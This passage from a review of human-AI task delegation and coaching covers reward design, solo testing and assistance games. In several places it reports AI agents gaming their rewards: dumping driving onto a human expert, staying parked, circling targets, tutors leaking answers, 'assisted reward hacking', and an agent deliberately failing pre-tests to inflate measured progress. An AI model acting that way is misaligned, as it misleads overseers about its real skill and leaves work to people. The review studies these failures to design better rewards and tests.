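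Woodward and colleagues say they added the penalty to make the delegation easy to see in the results. They do not present it as protection against a failure, and they call the results preliminary.

The two papers' experiments show that a shared reward can leave the division of labour unsettled and that a modest penalty can shift it. They don't address the main question of coaching, which is whether an agent can make a person more skilled. The principal and the prime received the target from the game and learned from the reward to collect objects. Both also learned to collect when trained alone, so they didn't need an assistant to teach them.

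### Has anyone observed the failure?

We found no documented case in which an agent meant to learn a task made its human teacher better at it but remained unable to do it itself. In the closest case, the person could already do the task.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained an agent to drive in a simulator. A human expert sat with hands on the steering wheel and took over when the agent was about to do something dangerous. Whenever the expert took over, the program raised its estimate of the value of the expert's action and lowered its estimate for the action the expert overruled. The agent received no reward from the simulator.

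These estimates described the human and the agent driving together. A car that heads for the edge of the road is in a fairly good position if an expert is about to grab the wheel. Li and colleagues therefore added a cost for causing a takeover,

C = 1 − cos(θ),

where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the expert's, if we draw each combination of steering and acceleration as an arrow. The cost is zero when the two point the same way and rises to 2 when they are opposite.

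With this penalty, the agent trained for about 50 minutes, and the expert drove for about 27% of the steps. The agent then reached its destination in 83% of test drives on unfamiliar roads without the expert. When the researchers trained another agent without the penalty, it drove straight towards the edge of the road. They wrote that it "learns to abuse human expert to take over all the time". Its estimated values rose, but it never reached the destination when tested alone.

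This is close to the failure defined earlier. The designers wanted an agent that could drive, but the teacher ended up doing more of the work, and the agent failed when it was alone. However, the score that rose was the program's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than a rise in an outside measure of driving. The researchers also ran this version only once, with one person. And the expert already knew how to drive, so the agent left the work to its teacher without teaching anything.

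An effort penalty can also backfire. In another single run, Li and colleagues deducted a flat 1 point for each takeover. That agent learned to stay parked at the start, which also gave it a success rate of zero. They suspect the expert sometimes reacted late, so the penalty fell on a correct action that was already getting the car out of trouble. The easiest way for the agent to avoid the penalty was then not to drive. Counting the teacher's effort is not enough if the score penalizes the wrong action or gives the agent too little reason to attempt the task.

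Other research shows agents changing what people do. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes a cooperative cooking game in which an AI kept blocking the onions until its partner left them alone, which freed the pair to earn a bonus for tomatoes. An AI that could figure out its partner's strategy scored roughly 50% more points. The AI changed how its partner played, but it could cook well itself, and the partner wasn't there to teach it.

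Research on neural interfaces comes closer to the problem of working out who has learned. In a 2026 experiment by Madduri and colleagues, people moved a cursor with electrical signals from their muscles, using a program called a decoder that turned the signals into movement. The decoder and the user adapted to each other. The team found that the decoder's settings affected how users behaved, so an algorithm's training had changed what a person did. This was not a failure, because both sides were supposed to adapt.

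It is difficult to say by how much. The team estimated each user's control rule from how the muscle signals related to the cursor and target positions over a short period. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, points out that changing the decoder also changes which positions occur, so the estimate can shift even though the user is still following the same rule. He also constructs the opposite case, in which the user's rule changes but the estimate does not.

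His proof shows that this confusion is possible, but not that it was large in the experiment. But if the clerk's assistant starts passing her easier batches, her results will improve without any change in her skill, and the firm may wrongly think it has coached her.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the failure doesn't happen. To find one, researchers would have to test the agent alone and measure the person's skill before and after. Li and colleagues tested the agent alone but had no reason to measure the person's skill.

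The agent would also need something to teach. The assistant on the grid had no information that could make the principal better at collecting, so the experiment could not have produced coaching, however much reward coaching would have earned. A fair test would need an agent with useful information and a person with room to improve, as in the invoice example, where the assistant has the record of complaints and the clerk gets half her batches wrong.

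## Rewards and tests aimed at the agent's own learning

A designer who wants the assistant to learn can change what the training score counts, or test the assistant without the clerk present. The table applies the main options to the 20-batch invoice example. The score includes the clerk's effort only in the second row.

| What the score counts | Assistant learns | Assistant coaches | Learning wins if |
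|---|---|---|---|
| Correct batches | 135 | 162 | never |
| Correct batches, minus c for each batch the clerk works on | 135 − 5c | 162 − 20c | c > 1.8 |
| Correct batches, minus a fixed 100 | 35 | 62 | never |
| Only the batches the assistant places correctly | 135 | 0 | always |
| Correct batches, plus b for each batch spent on lessons | 135 + 5b | 162 | b > 5.4 |
| Correct batches, plus w times a solo test | 135 + 90w | 162 | w > 0.3 |

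Most of these scores also make some unwanted behaviour profitable.

### Charging for the human's effort

With an effort penalty, learning is the better option when c is above 1.8. In the grid games of Woodward and colleagues, a penalty of this kind shifted most of the collecting to the assistant.

The penalty c applies to teaching as well as to ordinary work. Suppose a hurried lesson of three batches would leave the assistant right 75% of the time instead of 90%. The office would then score 127.5 − 3c, which is more than the full lesson earns if c is above 3.75. So raising the penalty from 2 points to 4 would shift the advantage from a well-taught assistant to a badly taught one.

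It also discourages corrections. Once the assistant gets 90% of batches right, a check by the clerk saves at most 1 point per batch on average. If checking a batch takes as much effort as sorting it, the check subtracts c points, and c is already above 1.8. The clerk doesn't see the score and might keep checking anyway, but the assistant would score higher if it never asked her to.

If the designer penalized sorting but not teaching, the clerk, once coached, could sort every batch as a "demonstration" while the assistant watched, and the office would score 162 with no penalty.

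It also helps to penalize the agent for the human time its failures take up. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) does this with a robot that can ask a person to steer it remotely. Before each attempt, the program predicts how likely each of its own controllers is to succeed, then picks one or asks the person. It counts both the time she spends steering and the time she spends recovering the robot after a failure, so a failure adds to the total even if the program didn't ask her to steer. One controller learns from her demonstrations and from practice, and the robot relies on her less as it improves. The method reduced human effort in two simulated tasks and one real one.

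*Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) describes a planner that schedules teaching in advance. Given the upcoming tasks, it searches for the way to finish them with the least total effort from human and robot. For each task, the robot can act, leave it to the human or learn a new skill. The planner schedules a lesson only if the skill covers enough later tasks to make up for the effort of teaching it, so a one-off task may stay with the human. The invoice example has a similar threshold, since learning there is worthwhile only on a long enough job. Such a planner suits a firm that wants to minimize total effort, but not one that wants a trained assistant even if the training takes more effort than it saves.

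Under one rule in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a robot asks for a person's preference if it is unsure what she wants, and asks for a lesson if it is unsure of its skill. She then doesn't have to teach a full lesson when the robot only needs to know what she wants.

### Subtracting a baseline

The clerk earned 100 points before the assistant arrived, so it may seem fair to credit the assistant only with the rest. With c = 0, learning then scores 35 and coaching scores 62. The gap is still 27 points, because subtracting the same number b from two strategies' scores leaves the difference as it was:

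(R₁ − b) − (R₂ − b) = R₁ − R₂.

Baselines have other uses. In *SocraticPO*, a method for training language models with a teacher's hints, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note that training programs often use baselines to reduce variance, the random scatter in the updates. *WST* (2025) trains one model to write instructions for another. The reward is the second model's score with the instructions minus its average score over ten attempts without them, so a reward above zero means the instructions helped. In the accounts office, a reward above zero would show that something had improved, but not who had learned.

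A baseline can change the result if it depends on the clerk's current skill. Suppose the firm subtracts what she could now earn alone on the batches that remain after the teaching or coaching. After coaching, she could earn all 162 points alone, so coaching is worth 162 − 162 = 0. If the assistant has learned instead, she could earn 75 points alone on the last 15 batches, so learning is worth 135 − 75 = 60.

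The assistant would then gain whenever the clerk got worse. If her accuracy fell from 50% to 30%, the baseline would drop from 75 to 45 and the assistant's reward would rise from 60 to 90, even though no more invoices were sorted correctly. A fixed baseline avoids this problem because the assistant cannot affect it, but for the same reason it gives the assistant no incentive to learn.

### Crediting the agent's own work

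The score could instead count only the batches that the assistant places correctly. Learning would then earn 135 points and coaching would earn none.

The assistant now gains by taking over any batch, including those the clerk wants to keep or sorts better than it does. Suppose she handles five batches from a difficult supplier and always gets them right, while the assistant would get 60% right. Taking them over earns the assistant 30 points but leaves the office 20 points worse off. She may also enjoy that part of the job, which the score doesn't measure.

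*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze game that shows how such an agent could waste moves. A language model and a person each control a figure, and the pair succeeds when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure moves per turn, and the model chooses which. In some mazes the person starts five steps from the exit and the model seven. A model rewarded only when its own figure reached the exit would walk the seven steps. The researchers instead set the pair a common goal, and the three strongest models gave the person the first move in about 80% of these mazes.

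The assistant could also get credit for the clerk's knowledge. If she tells it where each of 20 invoices goes and it puts them there, the record shows 20 correct placements by the assistant.

Liu and colleagues call the same problem in training assisted reward hacking. A language model can give a wrong answer, wait for the teacher's hint and still collect the full reward for the corrected answer. Their remedy is to pay less for answers that needed help. At attempt k, the reward is

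- 1 for a correct answer if k = 1,
- μₖ₋₁ for a correct answer if k is 2 or more,
- 0 for a wrong answer,

where μₖ₋₁ is the average reward over all earlier attempts in the same batch of problems.

For example, suppose a model tries ten problems and gets four right without help. Its average reward is 0.4, so each answer it corrects after one hint earns 0.4. If it corrects three of the six wrong answers, the average over all 16 attempts is (4 + 3 × 0.4)/16 = 0.325, which is the reward for a correct answer after two hints.

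Liu and colleagues prove that a correct answer after help never counts against the model in its updates, though it counts for less than an earlier success. Their declining reward avoids the problem in the driving experiment described earlier, where a flat penalty for each takeover taught the agent to stay parked, because a success with help still earns more than a failure, which earns nothing. In their experiments on undergraduate science questions, the method performed worse without either the hints or the declining reward.

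The method works because the program records exactly when help arrives. But a clerk might help in ways it doesn't record, for example by frowning when the assistant reaches for the wrong pile, or by giving it only the easy invoices.

### Paying for lessons

A designer might also reward the teaching itself, since learning depends on it. Suppose the office earns b extra points for each batch it spends on lessons. Learning then earns more than coaching if b is above 5.4. If b is above 9, a lesson is worth more than a sorted batch, and the assistant does best by taking lessons forever. A bonus between 5.4 and 9 seems to work, however long the job lasts.

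It fails if watching the clerk counts as a lesson for the assistant. Once coached, the clerk could sort 18 batches while the assistant watches. The office would then earn 162 + 18b, which is more than it would earn by having the assistant learn the task, for any value of b.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a general argument against rewarding useful steps. Its example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and waits a long time on average before it can leave. It then reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state.

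If M = 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full cycle lasts 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. The designer might see that the intermediate state leads to the goal and reward it with 1 point instead of subtracting 1. An agent that keeps going to the goal would then score 21 points per cycle, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state would score 1 point on every step. Training therefore favours staying, although by the designer's real standard staying loses 1 point per step, the worst result any strategy can produce.

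The mistake can be much smaller than this. Marklund and colleagues write r for the reward the designer really cares about and V for the value of a state, which measures how much future reward the best strategy can expect from there. A stated reward r̂ mixes the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

They prove that, for any fixed minimum of β above zero, the best strategy under r̂ stays in the intermediate state forever if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this three-state world, but they expect the same problem in other settings where the goal is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding step is easy to repeat. Learning to sort fits that description quite well, because the assistant can learn the scheme only once but could take another lesson any day.

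Their imagined AI therapist is similar to the case of endless lessons. It treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a short time, then for longer periods. If it gets a reward for each short success, it gets more reward by asking for short successes again and again than by curing the patient, which would end the rewards.

Real programs have done similar things. Marklund and colleagues cite a program in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. Another program earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, and learned to ride around the destination indefinitely.

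A method from 1999, which Marklund and colleagues also cite, prevents such loops. It assigns every situation a number called a potential, adds to the agent's reward when the potential rises, and subtracts from it when the potential falls. The cyclist who approaches and then rides away therefore gains nothing overall. The method can speed up learning, but it keeps the original ranking of strategies. It wouldn't fix the invoice example, because coaching would still be 27 points ahead.

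### Paying for progress

The designer could reward learning directly by measuring how much the learner has improved. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) compared six ways to do this in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of programs that could advise each other.

In their system, an agent can ask its partner for advice, and the partner can suggest an action or decline. Training alternates between a phase where the agents learn the task with whatever advice they get and a phase where they learn when to ask and what to advise. In the second phase, the asker and the adviser receive the same reward, which is meant to reflect how much the asker learned from the advice.

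The table shows the six rewards and how well the agents did afterwards in three small games. In the formulas, θ is the settings of the learner's program before an update (t) and after it (t+1). V is the pair's expected reward, and V̂ is the learner's own estimate of its future reward. L measures the error in the learner's predictions over one update, and δ is the gap between a prediction and its revision one step later. Q is the adviser's estimate of how good an action is.

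| Reward for advising | Formula | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no teaching) | – | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Joint value gain | V(θₜ₊₁) − V(θₜ) | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Q-teaching | Q(best action) − Q(learner's intended action) | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Temporal-difference gain | size of δₜ − size of δₜ₊₁ | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Loss gain | L(θₜ) − L(θₜ₊₁) | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
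| Loss gradient gain | squared size of the gradient of L | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Value estimation gain | 1 if V̂ is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Only value estimation gain did better than no teaching in all three games. Joint value gain measures improvement in performance after the advice, which is what a designer would most naturally want, but it did worse than no teaching in two games. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute this to noisy measurements. They suggest that value estimation gain does best because its yes-or-no threshold filters out some of the noise.

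That reward also has a weakness, because it relies on the learner's own estimate of how well it will do. In the driving experiment, the agent's estimated values rose even though it never reached its destination alone.

The researchers also tried training advisers on the ordinary task reward. In the repeated game, the score rose as the advisers improved, but learners trained by the finished advisers did badly when tested on their own. The advisers had always recommended the highest-scoring action, never an exploratory one that might have taught the learner something. Similarly, a clerk who dictates every placement would raise the count of correct batches without necessarily teaching the learner.

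In the hallway game, the two agents advised each other when there was no penalty for giving advice. With a penalty of 0.5 for each piece of advice, one agent kept advising and the other mostly stopped. An effort penalty can similarly suppress teaching along with work.

An agent rewarded for progress can also gain by doing badly on the opening test. Suppose the assistant could place 3 of 10 test batches on arrival and can place 9 after the lessons. At 10 points per batch, it earns 60 points for its progress. If it got all ten wrong at the start, it would earn 90 for reaching the same final skill. The agent can learn to do this only if training also shapes how it behaves in the opening test. For example, an assistant that trains across many offices, with a test before and after the lessons in each, would earn more by failing the opening tests. It could also gain by forgetting and relearning,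 if the firm rewards gains and doesn't deduct losses.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, avoid the problem by measuring the starting level in advance. They reverse the usual roles and train an AI tutor to improve a student, which is another language model whose weights stay fixed. Before any conversation begins, the student tries the test problem 16 times. The tutor can't influence that result, so it can't make the student look worse at the start. If the student does better afterwards, the learning gain is

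(success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

The division makes a gain on a hard problem count as much as a gain on an easy one. It would also weaken the incentive to start badly, but not remove it. The assistant that improves from 30% to 90% would score 0.86, while the one that pretends to start from zero would score 0.90.

Once the agent can't affect the starting level of skill, subtracting that level from the final one doesn't change which strategy earns the most reward, so the designer might as well reward the final level alone.

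### Testing the agent alone

A solo test measures that final level. If the firm uses it only as a measurement, it can discover that the assistant hasn't learned, but training will still favour coaching. If it adds the result to the reward, the total becomes

shared reward + w × solo test score.

Suppose that on a test of 10 batches, an assistant that learned to sort earns 90 points and one that only coached the clerk earns none. With c = 0, learning scores higher if 135 + 90w is greater than 162, or w is above 0.3. With an effort penalty, the required weight falls to 0.3 − c/6. If the firm starts after the clerk has already had coaching, teaching the assistant gives up 45 points instead of 27, so w must be above 0.5.

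A very large weight would favour practice at the office's expense. Suppose five more batches of lessons would raise the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 95%. The office would lose 40 points and the lessons would add 5w, so the gain would outweigh the loss only if w were above 8. The designer therefore has a wide range of weights to choose from, which is an advantage over the effort penalty and the lesson bonus.

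The test has to remove the teacher's help completely. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an earlier method for training AI tutors, which tests the student on the same problem after the conversation and penalizes poor teaching. Its designers expected that without the penalty, the tutor would give away many answers. Macina and colleagues point out that the student can still see the tutor's words during that test, so the easiest way for the tutor to raise the reward is to tell the student the answer.

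The researchers' own test uses a new version of the problem and replaces everything the tutor said with a placeholder, leaving only what the student wrote, so giving the answer away no longer raises the score. But a tutor trained on this test alone still gave away the solution in 61% of its conversations, with the same measured gain. The researchers conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". They added two rules that penalize a conversation by a fixed amount if the tutor gives away the solution or states something false.

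The student in this study was a program, so the 61% figure may not hold for people. But the reasoning applies to the invoice assistant. A solo test rewards it for learning but not for later using what it learned. If the clerk is also good at sorting and the assistant isn't penalized for her effort, it can pass the test and then leave the work to her.

The timing of the test also matters. The tutors also stopped gradually reducing their support, for example by setting independent work, because the reward was based on a single conversation and the benefits of this approach come later. The firm could repeat the solo test a month later to see whether the assistant still remembers the scheme.

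A test that is part of the reward is also a weaker check on the result, since the agent will learn to exploit any flaw in it. Macina and colleagues used one model to judge conversations during training and a different one for the final evaluation, along with outside benchmarks. The firm could likewise keep a second set of test batches that never affects the reward.

### Controls

The test batches must be new to the assistant. It can see which past batches drew complaints, so it might recognise an old one without understanding the scheme. Macina and colleagues had a model rewrite each problem with different numbers or a different story but the same solution structure. The model then solved its own version without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the version if its answer didn't match. They also discarded versions that were too much easier or harder than the original. The office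 could use new invoices from familiar suppliers and some from suppliers the assistant has never seen.

The assistant should also do the whole task, including the start. In some methods for training language models, a stronger model writes the opening of a solution and the learner writes the rest. *PIVOT* (2026) warns that a learner trained this way may not learn to write the opening itself. Likewise, if the clerk always makes the first split between goods and freight, the assistant may have learned only the steps that follow.

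If the assistant will work with other people, the firm should have a new teacher instruct it in an unfamiliar scheme, then test it without the teacher. Woodward and colleagues suggest training assistants with a population of partners so that they adapt less to any single one. An assistant that learns well from its usual clerk but badly from a stranger has probably learned the clerk's habits.

The firm also needs a record of who did what. In the maze experiment, the log recorded who moved, which direction the model recommended, and whether the person followed it. Li, Liu and colleagues first tested four models alone. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B solved nearly every maze, while Command R solved 22%. The models then played 480 games with people.

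The share of first moves that each model gave to the person depended on who was closer to the exit:

| Model | Model closer | Equal distance | Person closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

How often a model involved the person is, by itself, weak evidence of how well it cooperated. Averaged over the three conditions, Command R gave away 42.5% of first moves and GPT 5.6 Sol 27.5%, but the solo test and the breakdown by condition suggest that Command R handed over moves without much regard to who was better placed to make them. The evidence is limited because the only human players were four of the paper's authors.

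The log also had to record who chose a move separately from who made it. When the models let the person move first, they always recommended a direction, so the model had a part in the choice even though the person made the move. The invoice log should likewise show whether the clerk told the assistant where to put an invoice, or the assistant suggested a pile and she put it there.

Keeping such a record can change how people work. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measured workers' accuracy before and after they saw an AI's recommendations. The AI alone was right 85% of the time, and no worker matched that unaided. Every worker improved with its advice, but they improved less when others could see how much they relied on it. Of the workers who would have beaten the AI's accuracy with its help in private, one in four did not when their reliance was visible. A clerk who knows her manager reads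 the log may turn down help she would otherwise have accepted.

Finally, the firm should *test the clerk alone*, before and after. These invented scores on 10 test batches show why:

| What happened | Clerk alone, before | Clerk alone, after | Assistant alone, after | Pair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant learned | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Assistant coached the clerk | 50 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Both learned | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
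| Assistant learned, clerk forgot | 50 | 30 | 90 | 90 |

The pair scores 90 every time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues for the same reason that an assessment should look at how a joint gain came about and whether the person is still actively involved in the thinking.

Many experiments already measure people and AI systems separately. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped people was which of the two did better alone. People working with AI clearly outperformed unaided people when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. This supports testing each alone, though a person who does better with an AI's help hasn't necessarily learned anything.

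### Tasks that need a human

Some tasks require two participants. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' hallway game, the agents earn a point only if they reach opposite ends, so an agent alone can't score. Similarly, an agent can't complete a payment alone if only a manager may approve it.

The tester can pair the agent with a stand-in who does only the human's part of the task. If the task involves payments, the stand-in would approve correct files and reject faulty ones, without explaining the faults or fixing them. The firm could then compare the agent's results with those of an untrained copy.

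An AI that scores well alone doesn't necessarily work well with a person. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, human involvement often reduced performance. GPT 5.6 Sol took the shortest route in every solo maze, but that result couldn't show whether it would let a person who was closer to the exit go first.

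A solo test also can't show whether the agent asks for help at the right moments. Zhao (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, found that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when they should step in. An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure may still not ask about an invoice the clerk would have wanted to see. To measure how often this happens, the firm has to let the two work together and then ask the clerk which invoices the assistant should have brought to her.

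## Assistance games: learning what the human wants

Most of the scores in the previous section contain a number the designer has to choose, such as the effort cost c or the weight w of the solo test. If that number is wrong, the assistant coaches the human when it should be learning from them, or the reverse. In an assistance game, the score is instead whatever the human values, and the agent has to find out what that is.

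### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S (the states), T (the probability of each next state) and γ (the discount factor) mean the same as in the cooperative game described earlier. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. The other items deal with what the human wants:

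- Θ is the set of things the human might want. Each member θ stands for one possibility and stays the same throughout the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions if the human wants θ.
- P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action, and earn the same reward, R.

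For the clerk and her assistant, θ could contain her sorting scheme and the number of points c she loses by doing a batch of work. The designer set c in the earlier calculations, but here it is a fact about the clerk, and the assistant starts out knowing only a range of possible values for it.

The robot always tries to maximise the human's reward, and learning θ tells it how. In the earlier coffee example, the robot therefore wouldn't adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. The game also allows better ways to teach than having the robot watch somebody make coffee efficiently. The person can explain the steps, and the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol does or try making a cup under her guidance, even if the coffee turns out undrinkable.

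### How teaching and learning arise

R contains no term for teaching or learning. Both arise from the shared reward, as follows:

1. The robot's reward depends on θ, which it can't see. It has to choose actions by its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible θ.
2. A better belief sometimes leads to a better action. The robot may therefore gain from an action that reveals something about θ, even if the action earns nothing at the time.
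3. The human earns the same reward, so her score depends on what the robot does later, and so on its belief.
4. Her own actions change that belief. She gains by giving up some reward now if the robot's better actions later are worth more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the fourth step with a small game about office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

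Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who thinks only about her own turn makes two staples. A robot that expects this learns only that θ is below 0.5. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, and the pair earns 46.92.

If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values the two about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which brings the pair's total to 51. She earns 0.02 points less on her own turn, but the pair's total is 4.08 points higher.

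Making one of each is better when 51 is greater than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects an expert demonstration.

The researchers also tested this in simulation, with a robot that watched a path through a grid and then moved around the grid alone. The expert path went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was but little else. A path chosen to be instructive visited several valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive paths. The demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot would interpret their paths, which human teachers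 usually don't know.

### Reducing two players to one

Games in which several players hold private information are extremely hard to solve. An assistance game is easier because only one piece of information, θ, is private.

The game can be recast with a coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human an instruction for each possible θ, in the form "if you want this, do that". Because only the coordinator makes decisions, the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing the whole state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its hidden states are just the pairs of a world state and a θ. With 1,000 world states and 12 possible sorting schemes, there are 12,000 hidden states.

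The robot can therefore play optimally from the present state and its belief, without remembering the whole history. The problem is still large. If the clerk has three possible actions and twelve possible schemes, the coordinator must choose among 3¹², or 531,441, lists at every step. The solution also assumes that both players follow a plan they agreed on before the human learned θ, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can program a real person to follow such a plan.

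### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant knows everything in the 20-batch example except c, how much the clerk minds the work. It thinks c is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and asking her loses 1 point.

| Assistant's plan | If c = 0 | If c = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach without asking | 162 | 102 | 132 |
| Learn without asking | 135 | 120 | 127.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 161 | 119 | 140 |

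If the assistant doesn't ask, it does best by coaching, and its expected score is 132 points. If it asks whether she minds the work, it coaches when she doesn't and learns when she does, which raises its expected score to 140. Her answer is worth 9 points before the penalty for asking is subtracted, so the assistant would ask whenever the penalty is less than 9 points.

The assistant would not ask if it thought c was either 0 or 1, because coaching would be better in both cases and the answer would not change its choice. It also would not ask when it was nearly sure of c. If asking deducts 1 point, the question is worth asking only when the assistant gives c = 3 a probability between about 6% and 96%.

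### Goal knowledge without skill

If the clerk says she doesn't mind the work, the assistant coaches her and never learns to sort. It gains goal knowledge, since it now knows something about what she wants, but no skill. It may not even learn her sorting scheme, because it can coach her from the record of complaints. In an assistance game, the agent has a reason to learn only the facts about the human's wishes that could change its actions.

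In the formal definition of an assistance game, the robot starts out uncertain only about θ, the parameters of the human's reward function. It knows T, the transition function, so it can work out what every action leads to, and the theory assumes that it can find the best plan once it knows the goal. To represent a robot that can't yet sort, the designer has to include its skill in the state and let lessons improve it. Taking a lesson is then one more action, which the robot chooses only if it leads to more of the human's reward. If her reward function ranks being coached to do the task herself higher, the robot's optimal choice is to coach her.

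There is a good case that this is the right answer. If the clerk likes sorting and nobody needs a trained assistant, learning loses the office 27 points and produces an ability that nobody will use. If the firm values a trained assistant at v points, the reward should include that value. At c = 0, learning is then better if v is above 27. If v is only 20, coaching is still better, because the value of a trained assistant doesn't make up for the 27 points lost.

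Getting v into the game is difficult. The clerk does the teaching, but the firm wants the assistant to take over. An assistance game has one human, and if that human is the clerk, the robot has no reason to take v into account. The set Θ may also leave v out. If every θ in Θ puts the value of a trained assistant at zero, nothing the clerk says or does can change the robot's estimate, because the robot can only choose among the possibilities the designer gave it.

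So coaching isn't a flaw in the assistance game itself, but the specification problem can return when the designer chooses the human and Θ. The assistance game still seems better than an ordinary reward, because a designer who is unsure about c or v can include a range of values and let the assistant ask, instead of committing to a single guess.

A designer who is sure the robot should work independently can use the two-phase version of the game described earlier, where the robot acts alone after the learning phase. The clerk's skill adds no reward once she has left, so coaching her is useless. That version would be a poor model of an office where she stays.

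### Assistance compared with reward learning

The usual alternative is *reward learning*, in which the agent starts training only after a program has estimated the reward. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) showed that an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

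In an assistance game, the robot can learn what the human wants while it acts. Suppose a person is building a house and the robot doesn't know the design. It can dig the foundation as soon as it sees the outline, watch what the person builds next, and leave the decorations until it knows more. With reward learning, the robot would have to work out the whole design before it started digging.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the player knows which house to build. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The player and assistant share a reward, which goes up by a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block and down by a point each time either does so incorrectly.

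The researchers first trained a program to imitate human players and kept it fixed while they trained assistants to help it. They then tested the pairs in 1,000 games with new houses.

| Builder | House completed | Human model's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With standard assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With best standard variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
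| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The standard assistant was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It contributed nothing, although PPO easily learned to build houses when it was given the design. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the shared reward was too noisy, since it also depended on the human model's actions. When the assistant doesn't have the design, its attempts to help can also be wrong and lose points.

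In AssistanceZero, one neural network predicts what the human will do and which actions will earn reward, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. In one game, the assistant had built the walls a block too high. The human removed one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

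This is good evidence that an assistant can learn a person's goal in a complex setting. But the training couldn't have produced coaching, because the human model was fixed and the assistant couldn't make it a better builder.

### Guarantees for repeated games

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how well a human and an assistant can do when they must work out how to communicate as they go. In each of T rounds, the human sees a new preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of rules, chosen with hindsight.

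Each player uses a learning algorithm that runs in a reasonable time. Together, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If they agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 1,000 points without a code and 100 with one.

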